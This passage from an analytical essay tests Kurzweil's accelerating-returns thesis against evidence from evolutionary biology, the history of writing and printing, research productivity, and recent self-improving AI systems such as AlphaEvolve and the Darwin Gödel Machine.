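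A φ of 0.8 still means that existing knowledge helps a great deal. Each researcher now adds roughly 160,000 times as much density per year as in the early 1970s, even though the percentage gain per researcher has fallen. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions whether constant exponential growth should be the baseline. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Whatever the baseline, the estimate of φ counts against Kurzweil's equation, because his double exponential requires percentage growth to rise.

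Bloom and colleagues also tested whether new technologies make up for diminishing returns in old ones, as Kurzweil's chain of S-curves requires. They looked at the whole American economy, because its overall growth would reflect new products. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but research productivity had fallen 41-fold. New technologies had therefore not kept research as productive as before, though economy-wide productivity growth is a much cruder measure of ideas than the number of transistors on a chip.

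### Gains from better algorithms

Kurzweil's formula counts calculations, but AI developers can also improve a system by getting the same result with fewer calculations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of how quickly language models have improved in this way. One, from Epoch AI, is that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated a threefold yearly gain after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

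At these rates, algorithms have improved far faster than hardware. Hardware price-performance rises 49% a year, or about 0.6 doublings, while algorithmic efficiency rises threefold to sixfold, or about 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. Together, these gains would make a given level of AI performance about 4.5 to 9 times cheaper each year.

Developers have also spent much more on training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Higher spending therefore explains most of the growth, and cheaper computing explains the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year.

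Better algorithms could make AI progress much faster than chip prices alone suggest, but a steady three- or sixfold gain each year is still exponential growth at a constant rate. The available estimates use different methods and cover too short a period to show whether the yearly gain is increasing.

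## Whether the whole sequence can be tested or only fitted to a curve

We can check a forecast about computers against the computers later sold, and Kurzweil's 2001 formula has already overshot. The claim that each new information carrier shortens the wait for the next is much harder to check. Kurzweil traces accelerating change back to the beginning of evolution on Earth, and only a handful of carriers have appeared since then.

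### What a mechanism adds to a curve

Suppose a doctor plots the number of flu cases in a town and extends the line. The forecast may hold for a week or two. A doctor who knows that flu spreads by contact can explain each new case and work out when growth should stop because too few people are left to infect. That doctor can also make predictions about towns whose data weren't used to build the theory, and estimate what will happen in a town that closes its schools.

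The theory of information carriers needs to explain why each carrier made the next one appear sooner. For some steps there is a believable reason. Printed books, for example, spread the mathematics and engineering that computer designers later learned. The early steps are harder to explain, because nobody has shown that a richer store of genes made the first neurons appear sooner.

An earlier step can be necessary for a later one without causing the sequence to accelerate. Printers need writing before they can print a text, but this fixes only the order of the steps, not their pace. Every prerequisite shortens the wait for what follows in the trivial sense that the next step would never happen without it. The earlier carriers cause acceleration only if something about them makes the later steps quicker.

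### Six waits and 99 lists

The approximate dates given earlier for seven carriers, counting toolmaking as one, leave only six waits to explain.

| Step | Approximate wait | Reduction from the previous wait |
|---|---|---|
| DNA to nervous systems | 3.6 billion years | |
| Nervous systems to stone toolmaking | 600 million years | 6-fold |
| Toolmaking to modern speech | 3 million years | 190-fold |
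| Speech to writing | 145,000 years | 22-fold |
| Writing to European printing | 4,700 years | 31-fold |
| Printing to programmable computers | 500 years | 9-fold |

The waits shrink every time, but by very different factors, so they don't follow a simple rule. The pattern is also less impressive than it looks. Each wait is longer than all the later ones combined, so the waits shrink in all 99 possible lists of three or more of these seven carriers. Writers who choose different carriers from the same history and all find acceleration are therefore not confirming each other's results. Recent events are also better recorded than ancient ones, which makes almost any list of milestones grow denser towards the present.

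Adding a carrier can break the pattern of successively shorter steps. Many biologists think that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, carried hereditary information before DNA did. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and an organism with a DNA genome existed by about 4.2 billion years ago. If life began on Earth, the step from RNA to DNA took at most 300 million years, and the step from DNA to neurons took at least twelve times as long. A defender of the law could count RNA and DNA as one carrier, but would need a reason other than preserving the pattern.

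### A line that begins before the Earth

The biologist Alexei Sharov ran into this fast start when he fitted a curve to the growth of genomes. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, estimated how much DNA was functional and not repeated in five groups of organisms, then plotted the logarithm of that amount against the date when each group appeared. The best straight line was

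log₁₀ *y* = 8.64 + 0.89*x*,

where *y* is the number of functional base pairs and *x* is the date in billions of years, with negative numbers for the past. This is exponential growth, 7.8-fold every billion years. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Group | Billion years ago | Functional base pairs | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 3.5 | 500,000 | 340,000 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.05 | 2.9 million | 6.5 million |
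| Worms | 1 | 73 million | 56 million |
| Fish | 0.5 | 130 million | 160 million |
| Mammals | about 0.125 | 480 million | 340 million |

The line accounts for 97% of the variation in the logarithms. Extended backwards, it reaches a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, more than 5 billion years before the Earth formed.

Sharov took this result seriously. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) argue that life began elsewhere, needed about 5 billion years to become as complex as bacteria, and reached the young Earth as frozen spores inside debris from another star system. The idea that life spreads between worlds is called panspermia. They also offer reasons for exponential growth. A gene that improves DNA copying helps every other gene survive, duplicated genes provide material for new ones, and new genes can serve more functions in a complex body.

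These feedbacks offer a plausible mechanism for larger genomes to grow faster, but they don't determine the growth rate or require it to stay the same for 10 billion years. Sharov's best argument for a constant rate is that the alternative looks odd. If life began on Earth, functional genomes would have grown about 100,000-fold in a few hundred million years, then only about 1,000-fold in the next 3.5 billion.

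The journal published the paper with its reviews, and two of the reviewers criticized the extrapolation. Eugene Koonin pointed out that all life was prokaryotic for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years of the record, but the graph has only one point for prokaryotes. He knew of no evidence that their largest genomes had grown in that time. Chris Adami compared the method to plotting his own marathon times, which had been falling in a straight line, and working out when he would break the speed of sound. He also argued that life can't have started with a few base pairs and must have begun with a jump to some minimum size.

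Adami's jump alone could reconcile the line with an origin on Earth only if it were very large. At 4.5 billion years ago, the line gives about 43,000 base pairs, far too many to come together by chance. Koonin's doubt about the constant rate is more serious, and later evidence supports it. At 4.2 billion years ago, the line gives about 80,000 base pairs, but the recent estimate for the last common ancestor of all life, described earlier, is at least 2.5 million. That is nearly as many as Sharov used for the first eukaryotes, 2 billion years later. On these figures, genomes grew quickly, stalled, and then grew again.

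Sharov told Koonin that if prokaryotic genomes had always grown more slowly than eukaryotic ones, life must be even older than 10 billion years. He also expected exponential growth only in the most successful groups, and attributed slower growth in the others to constraints such as poor copying of DNA. Given both arguments, it is hard to imagine a genome that would count as evidence against the exponential trend. Panspermia is easier to test. Sharov and Gordon predict that any microbes on Mars or the icy moons will have the same nucleic acids as life on Earth, although microbes carried on rocks knocked from one planet to another could produce the same result.

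Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, also found a statistical problem. Errors in the dates flatten a fitted line, which pushes the apparent origin of life too far back. They assumed a typical error of 500 million years and corrected for it by making the slope 14% steeper. The line then reached one base pair about 8.5 billion years ago, and the 95% prediction interval just included 4.5 billion. The data therefore can't rule out an origin on Earth. But the central estimate is still far older than the planet, so errors in the dates explain only a small part of the discrepancy, and the assumption of a constant rate probably explains more.

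*Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* (Juckett, 2026), the most recent version of the argument, uses more measures than earlier ones. It extends the trends in seven measures backwards, including genome length, the number of genes, cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell. On average, the trends reach very simple starting points 8.6 billion years ago. To check the method, Juckett extends the trend in the number of transistors on a chip backwards and finds that it falls to one in 1949, close to the invention of the transistor.

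The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Larger genomes tend to have more genes and to belong to larger cells, and all the lines rely on similar dates for the same groups of organisms. The transistor example works because engineers started with one transistor and then improved chips at a fairly steady rate. The dispute is over whether chemistry before life and evolution after it shared a single rate. Juckett lists the single rate as an assumption and calls the analysis speculative.

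### Two forecasts from the same past

Sharov and Gordon also accept that new carriers sped up evolution. They say that after a certain point genomes no longer capture the complexity of animals, since mice and humans have similar amounts of functional DNA. They therefore switch to other measures and report a much shorter doubling time at each stage:

- functional genome size: 376 million years (the 2006 formula gives about 340 million);
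- brain size in the human lineage: about 3 million years;
- the number of Chinese characters: roughly 800 years;
- scientific publications and patents: 15 to 25 years.

The units change at every step, which weakens what looks like good support for accelerating returns. A brain of twice the volume doesn't necessarily hold twice as much knowledge, and dictionaries keep characters that people have stopped using. If Sharov and Gordon had measured writing by the size of libraries instead of the number of characters, they would have found a different doubling time.

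They expect the complexity of civilisation to keep doubling about every 20 years, held back by falling birth rates, environmental damage and war, and see no sign of a singularity. Kurzweil looks at a similar history and expects the doubling time to keep shrinking. Both forecasts fit the past dates, so choosing between them requires a reason why the shortening should continue or stop.

### Comparing lineages and civilisations

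A better test is to look for places where the same step happened more than once, or where people lost a carrier.

Complex brains evolved at least twice. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny marine worm, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills and colleagues. Octopuses and crows both use tools, but neither has developed anything like human language. Most octopuses live short and largely solitary lives, which leaves them little chance to learn from each other. So a complex brain alone does not lead to the next carrier at any predictable speed.

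The missing cases are hard to interpret, however, because an innovation can look unique when it isn't. Mills and colleagues cite the photosynthetic parts of plant cells, which descend from a bacterium that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a one-off event until they recognised that an amoeba had done much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of its kind are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. Speech may also only look unique, since other human species such as Neanderthals may have had some form of it, and modern humans may have driven them to extinction.

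Writing offers a better sample because people invented it several times, probably independently. It appeared in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago, in China by about 3,200 years ago and in Mesoamerica at least 2,000 years ago. All three peoples had inherited speech from the same ancestors more than 100,000 years before, so the inventions came strikingly close together after a long wait. Culture may have accumulated at a similar speed in each region, as the law would suggest, but the climate had also become warmer and more stable after the last ice age, and people in all three regions had taken up farming and formed large societies that needed records. Speech alone doesn't explain why writing appeared when it did, or why many farming societies never invented it.

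The next steps took different lengths of time. It took about 4,700 years to get from Mesopotamian tablets to Gutenberg's press, but only about 2,100 to get from the oldest well-known Chinese inscriptions to the printed scroll of 868. China began printing nearly six centuries before Europe but did not develop the computer earlier. Mesoamerican scribes had not printed books by the time the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century. The Chinese and European cases were also not fully independent, since European printers used paper, a Chinese invention. These cases are too few to refute the succession claim, but they show no sign of a regular speed-up.

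If the theory is right, losing a carrier should slow discovery. Tasmania doesn't test this, because people there lost tools but kept speech. Greece comes closer, because the Greeks stopped writing after their palace states collapsed around 1200 BC and took it up again about four centuries later, with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians. Building and craftsmanship declined in the meantime, as the theory predicts, although Greek smiths also learned to work iron on a large scale. Population and long-distance trade fell too, so nobody can separate the effect of losing writing from the effects of the collapse that caused the loss.

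### Oxygen and the first long wait

Several other explanations could account for the long early waits, and the best supported is a shortage of oxygen. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Geobiologists agree that animals needed some oxygen to evolve, so more than half of the 3.6 billion years between DNA and nervous systems had passed before animals were possible.

It is less clear whether oxygen also explains the rest of that wait. Animals may need only 0.1 to 1% of today's oxygen level, and estimates for the billion years or so before they appeared range from 0.05 to 10%. In an experiment with yeast that grows in clusters, the clusters became much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but hardly grew with 27%, so a little oxygen could have held back large bodies. But yeast is an imperfect guide, because the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like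 tails that could move oxygen-rich water past their cells.

Humans need much more oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people can't live long-term below 53 to 59% of today's level, and open fires need about 88%. The air did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago. A species like ours, with smelting and steam engines, was therefore impossible for the first 91% of Earth's history, however much information its ancestors' genes held.

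Unlike a fitted curve, this explanation gives a physical reason for the delay, includes thresholds that researchers can measure in living organisms, and would be refuted by a fossil animal from before the rise of oxygen. But it explains only when a step became possible, not why organisms took it. It also doesn't explain the roughly 400 million years between breathable air and stone tools.

The oxygen story also involves feedback, since microbes released the oxygen that later made animals possible. This changed the chemistry of the air but did not improve how the microbes stored or copied information, so life sped up its own evolution without a new carrier.

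### Hard steps, populations and energy

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the long waits were a matter of luck. He noticed that humans had appeared late in the period when Earth can support life. On current estimates, 70 to 80% of that period is over. Carter argued that this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually evolved quickly, but not if it required a few "hard steps", each likely to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets would then never produce intelligent life, and those that did would usually do so late.

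In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With five steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to complete them all. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time.

Researchers often suggest five hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The history of life therefore seems to advance at an even pace when one lists these steps, but seems to accelerate when one lists information carriers.

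Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five steps was improbable. Each seems to have happened only once, but later extinctions may have hidden other attempts, or the first successful group may have prevented a second from emerging. They prefer to explain the timing by changes in the environment, and they suggest a test to distinguish the theories. If the origin of life or of photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are rare among Earth-like planets. Neither theory explains the waits between speech, writing and computers, which are far too short for these to be hard steps in Carter's sense.

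Population size may have opposite effects at the two ends of the sequence. Michael Lynch and John Conery argued in 2003 that selection removes slightly harmful extra DNA more efficiently in the huge populations of bacteria than in the smaller populations of large organisms. Genomes could then have grown because populations shrank, without any of Sharov's feedbacks. Koonin thought this explained an important part of the pattern, while Sharov treated large populations as only one of the constraints on bacteria. In human history, by contrast, larger populations can shorten the waits, as in Kremer's model.

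Energy is another possible limit. Nick Lane and William Martin argued in 2010 that bacteria can't support large genomes because making proteins from extra genes takes too much energy. On their account, complex cells escaped this limit by acquiring mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food. Lynch and Georgi Marinov later disputed the calculation. If Lane and Martin are right, a new source of energy ended the wait for complex genomes, and better storage of information was a result.

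These explanations can be combined with each other and with the succession claim. For example, oxygen could have determined when the first animals appeared, and printing could still have hastened the computer. But the explanations remove the need for a single cause behind all six waits.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known attack on Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level AI also needs software that can't be written without a deep understanding of how minds work. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their central claim, that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". They called this the complexity brake, meaning that each discovery reveals more detail to explain, so progress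 slows where Kurzweil expects it to speed up.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together. They thought a detailed brain scan would leave scientists with the same problem.

In the growth equation described earlier, the complexity brake means that the feedback exponent φ is below 1, and perhaps below zero. Allen and Greaves did not try to measure it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* similarly criticizes their claims about slow progress as too qualitative to show whether a goal will be out of reach by a given date. In the chip industry, φ seems to be about 0.8, which suggests that the brake is real but can be weak enough to overcome by adding researchers.

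In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and had not answered the arguments in his 2005 book. One of those arguments is that the brain can't be hopelessly complex, because the genome that guides its growth compresses to tens of millions of bytes. This underestimates the problem, because the genome is not a complete description of a brain. As Sharov and Gordon point out, DNA means nothing without a cell that already has the molecular machinery to read it. The brain also takes in a great deal of information after birth.

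Rapid progress in AI has since weakened Allen and Greaves's argument in another way. Developers trained large networks on text and other data without first working out how the brain produces thought. The complexity brake may still apply to neuroscience, but AI progress depended on neuroscience less than Allen and Greaves expected.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had raised a more basic objection in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (McDermott, 2006), that the trends Kurzweil cites don't prove that AI research will succeed. Faster machines make a good design easier to run, but someone still has to find one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in the same journal that human-level AI was a realistic prospect, even though Kurzweil had not proved that it was near (summarised in Proulx, 2007). Both positions are reasonable, and neither depends on the history of life, because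 AI can succeed even if neurons did nothing to hasten speech.

Other critics object to the shape of the curve. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess starts from Kurzweil's remark that a century's worth of progress will soon take 14 years, then seven, and keep halving. By the fifteenth period, about 28 years on, as much progress as in the whole twentieth century would take under eight hours. Bess considers this absurd and notes that real chain reactions stop when they run out of fuel or blow themselves apart.

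Repeated halving of this kind is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told the writer Kevin Kelly that he was comparing the Singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past. Even so, examples like the one Bess uses can lead readers to expect infinite growth.

Bess also says that grand narratives like Kurzweil's can be neither verified nor falsified, because nobody can stand outside history and see the whole of it. This is too strong for the succession claim. Independent inventions of writing and losses of literacy bear on that claim, though the cases are few and hard to separate from other changes.

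Kurzweil's dated forecasts are easier to judge, since they concern events he could not have used to build the theory. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined those he made in 1999 for 2009. Volunteers rated fewer than half of them as true or mostly true, while Kurzweil had put his own success rate at 86%. Much of the gap comes from vague wording, which leaves unclear, for example, whether a device counts as common if it exists but few people own it. Even a perfect score would mainly have shown that he understood the computer industry, because none of the forecasts concerned how one information carrier leads to another.

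## Machine systems that learn how to learn and improve

Software is a good place to test Kurzweil's feedback loop because a researcher can run a program with and without one of its parts, whereas nobody can rerun history without the printing press. The researcher can let the program change the procedure that improves it in one run, keep that procedure fixed in another, and compare how much the program improves in each.

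### A loop inside a loop

Meta-learning improves the learning procedure itself, not only performance on one task. In an inner loop, a learner works on a task. In an outer loop, a second procedure checks how well the learner did on many tasks and changes how it learns.

Suppose a learner has to find a hidden number. After each guess, it is told its error and corrects a fixed fraction of it. If the fraction is 10%, about 35% of the original error remains after ten corrections. An outer loop tries other fractions on other hidden numbers and keeps whichever leaves the smallest error. At 50%, only 0.1% of the original error remains after ten corrections, and the learner does equally well on numbers that the outer loop never used.

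At 100%, the second guess is always right, so the outer loop has nothing left to improve. The outer loop also never gets better at finding improvements, because it always uses the same method of trying fractions and keeping the best. Kurzweil's feedback loop requires the improved learner to help with the outer loop's work, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

Outer loops also take a lot of computation, because testing a way of learning requires letting learners use it. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes a small system that trained 32 learners at a time and replaced each one after 100,000 to 1 million steps of experience. Training them took 182 million steps, enough for roughly 700 lifetimes, and measuring their performance took another 43 million.

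### How far evolution resembles learning

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution is a learning process. As *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* (2026) summarises their view, past selection leaves a kind of memory that shapes later evolution.

The parallel has a mathematical basis in the way genes switch each other on and off. A network of such genes resembles a neural network, in which connections of different strengths link simple units. Watson and others had shown in a model that natural selection changes the connections between genes in the same way that learning changes those in a neural network. *Evolutionary Connectionism* extends the comparison. Selection for what benefits the whole organism corresponds to learning from rewards, while selection on separate species can correspond to learning without rewards if it happens to stabilise the whole ecosystem.

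If the parallel holds, what helps machines learn should also help organisms evolve. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues tested this in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017), using simulated gene networks that produced insect-like forms. They defined a family of eight forms built from different combinations of the same parts, such as wings and antennae. Selection favoured three of the eight in turn. The researchers then checked which forms the evolved networks tended to produce from random starting points.

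| Conditions | Forms that the networks produced |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise that matches none of the three targets |
| Every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the targets | Mostly past targets, but new members more often than without noise |
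| Every 20,000 generations, with a fitness cost for each connection | The whole family of eight |

The connection cost worked best because a network with few connections can't memorise each target separately. It has to represent the targets' parts, which it can then recombine. Without noise or connection costs, the networks fitted the three past targets better and better, but their fit to the whole family of targets improved at first and then got worse, which machine-learning researchers call over-fitting. Networks that evolved with noise or connection costs also adapted faster to new targets.

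The parallel between machine learning and evolution is limited because an engineer can detect over-fitting by testing the learner on held-back data, then stop training when the results get worse. Natural selection can't test organisms in environments that don't exist yet. Kouvaris and colleagues also had to tune the connection cost, since a very low cost led to over-fitting and a very high one kept the networks from learning anything. In nature, the cost isn't necessarily at a helpful level.

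The new forms were also recombinations of familiar parts, so they would not help in an environment that required a new kind of part. Once a network could produce the whole family, it had nothing more to learn. The simulations show how selection can improve evolvability without foresight, but they give no reason to expect the improvement to speed up.

### From self-modifying programs to AI-generating algorithms

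The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in his 1987 thesis that evolutionary search could also improve the programs that carry out the search. He later designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help one program and hinder another. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version became possible only with agents based on large language models.

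In 2016 Henok Mengistu, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune selected for evolvability directly. They bred simulated robots, choosing parents by how varied their offspring's behaviour was instead of by how well the parents performed. This produced more evolvable robots than ordinary selection did, but it took a lot of computation because every candidate needed many offspring.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed combining such methods into an "AI-generating algorithm" that would produce general AI with as little human design as possible. It would learn the structure of neural networks and the algorithms that train them, and generate the environments in which they learn. Clune thought generating the environments would be the hardest part, and researchers had done the least work on it.

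Clune based the proposal partly on the history of machine learning. In computer vision, for instance, researchers first programmed whole systems by hand. Later they designed visual features by hand and let a program learn to use them, and from about 2012 they let networks learn everything from images. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the learning systems themselves too.

Clune also argued that the approach had already worked once, when evolution produced the human mind from simple beginnings. This shows that a simple process can produce intelligence, but not that it can do so quickly. Clune acknowledged that evolution had needed an enormous amount of computation. He thought his approach was more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, but he was very unsure.

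### Learning rules that a machine discovered

Research on Clune's second part, learned learning algorithms, has made clear progress in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. People normally write the rule that determines how the program changes after each experience. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), a machine learned this rule in toy environments, and the rule also worked, to some extent, on Atari video games.

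Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, did this on a much larger scale. Many agents, each playing in its own environment, learned with the same rule, which was itself a neural network. At first, the rule changed the agents at random. The outer loop repeatedly adjusted it to improve the agents' performance.

The researchers trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. The learned rules outperformed or were competitive with the best human-written rules on several benchmarks. They also worked for agents much larger than those used in the original training. Training on more environments, and more varied ones, produced better rules.

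These gains carried over to new tasks, though mostly to tasks for one agent. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) points out that when two agents cooperate, each one's learning changes the problem the other has to solve.

People still chose the environments and rewards and designed the outer loop. The discovered rule trained new agents, but those agents did not discover the next rule. Disco103 came from running the search on more training environments, not from using Disco57 to improve the search. The project therefore produced a better learner but did not test whether better learners speed up further discovery.

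### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve comes closer to a closed loop, because it has improved the training of the language models it runs on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person supplies a problem, a starting program and code that scores any solution.
2. Language models read some earlier programs with their scores and propose changes.
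3. The system runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. It stores promising programs in a database, from which it draws the next examples.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

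To test whether building on earlier programs mattered, the researchers gave the language models the original program every time, and the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. Results were also worse with only a small language model, so a better model makes AlphaEvolve better. AlphaEvolve also improves its own search in one respect, because the models can rewrite the instructions they receive. Turning this off worsened results on the one problem where the researchers tried it.

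Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. It also found a better way to divide up large multiplications in the training of Gemini, the language model behind AlphaEvolve. This made an important piece of code 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

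The saving was small because that code accounted for little of the training time. A 23% speed-up reduces the code's running time by about 19%, so if this cut total training time by 1%, the code had taken up only about 5% of it. Even if the code ran instantly, training would be only about 5% shorter. Further savings would have to come from other parts of the system.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle of the loop takes months. If each cycle took three months and cut training time by another 1%, training speed would double in about 17 years. Large gains in model quality would matter more, but faster training leads to those only if developers use the time saved well.

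People also do much of the work before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The method applies only where a program can score the results.

A score can also rise without the search getting better. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for better bounds on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. The results improved when each new program started from the best solution its parent had found. A later program could therefore score higher simply because it inherited a better solution.

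### A coding agent that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that improve their own code. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including tools for editing files and instructions for tackling a task. Each agent studies its failures on a set of programming problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system uses tests on the same kind of problem in place of the Gödel machine's proofs.

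The system keeps every agent that can still edit code. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, but those that already have many working offspring are less likely to be chosen. A weak agent can therefore still lead to a strong one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it solved 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The best agents could edit single passages instead of whole files. They also made several attempts at a problem and chose the best one.

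For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved early on but soon slowed down, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This is good evidence that improving the agent that makes the changes helped. Another version, which kept only the latest agent, also did worse, because one bad change made later progress harder.

The gains carried over unevenly. When the researchers switched to a newer language model, the evolved software raised that model's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 30 for the agent evolved on SWE-bench.

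The language model, the test problems and the method of choosing parents never changed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer one. They also assumed that an agent that is better at programming problems is better at improving itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, but the same assumption would not hold for an agent that writes poetry.

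Later systems relax different parts of this design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This revives the idea of selecting for evolvability. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine still couldn't change one part of itself, a procedure written for coding that analysed each agent's results and selected what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure inside the program, so the system could rewrite how it made improvements as well as how it solved tasks.

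On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 rounds, about as large a gain as its predecessor's. The researchers then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Predicting paper decisions | Robot rewards |
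|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original agent makes all changes | 0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The editable improver clearly beat the fixed original one. Its lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, so it roughly matched what people could achieve by adapting the improver themselves. The rise from 0 to 0.710 also overstates how much the system learned about papers, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format, and some of the gain came from fixing that.

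Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a better improver helps with the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They took improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, kept them fixed, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The median gain was 0.630, compared with none for the original improver. Transferring only the improver gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the software for solving tasks gave 0.100, so most of the benefit came from a better way of making improvements.

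The evolved improvers had added ways to record scores and write notes for later versions. In one note, an improver wrote that an agent from round 55 had been accurate but too harsh on papers, while one from round 64 was more balanced, and suggested combining their strengths. Keeping such records resembles the proposed role of information carriers on a small scale, since later versions could build on what earlier ones had learned. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the system with only the notes removed, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed.

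### Repeated improvement or compounding

Improvement compounds if each improver produces a better one and the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next. The transfer test covers the first step, because the evolved improvers did far better than the original. A full test would also have an evolved improver produce a successor, then give both the same new task and number of rounds. If the successor had no advantage, the process would have stalled after one step.

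The closest test that Zhang and colleagues ran gave a weak result. They let the system keep changing its improver for 200 rounds of mathematical grading, starting from either the evolved agents or the original one. The runs that started from evolved agents improved faster at first, but they finished at 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. The score of 0.640 was also barely above the 0.630 that the evolved improvers had reached in 50 rounds without changing.

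This doesn't rule out compounding. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains become harder as scores rise, and a grader designed by people scored only 0.670 on the same test. Starting from that grader, the best result with an evolved improver was 0.700. A task with more room for improvement might reveal a lasting advantage. They conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

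At least one of these systems has gone beyond repeated improvement by producing a better improver, whose advantage carried over to a new task. None has shown gains that keep growing from one generation of improvers to the next. Both self-modifying systems changed only the software around a fixed language model, so the model's abilities limited what the agents could discover. AlphaEvolve did speed up the training of its own model, but it shortened training time by only 1%.

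## Whether AI is the next information carrier

An information carrier has to store information, copy it and pass it on, which AI models already do. AI doesn't have to improve its own code to count as a carrier, since a book carries information without rewriting itself. Whether AI continues the sequence of carriers depends on whether it holds more information than earlier ones, speeds up discovery or shortens the wait for the next carrier.

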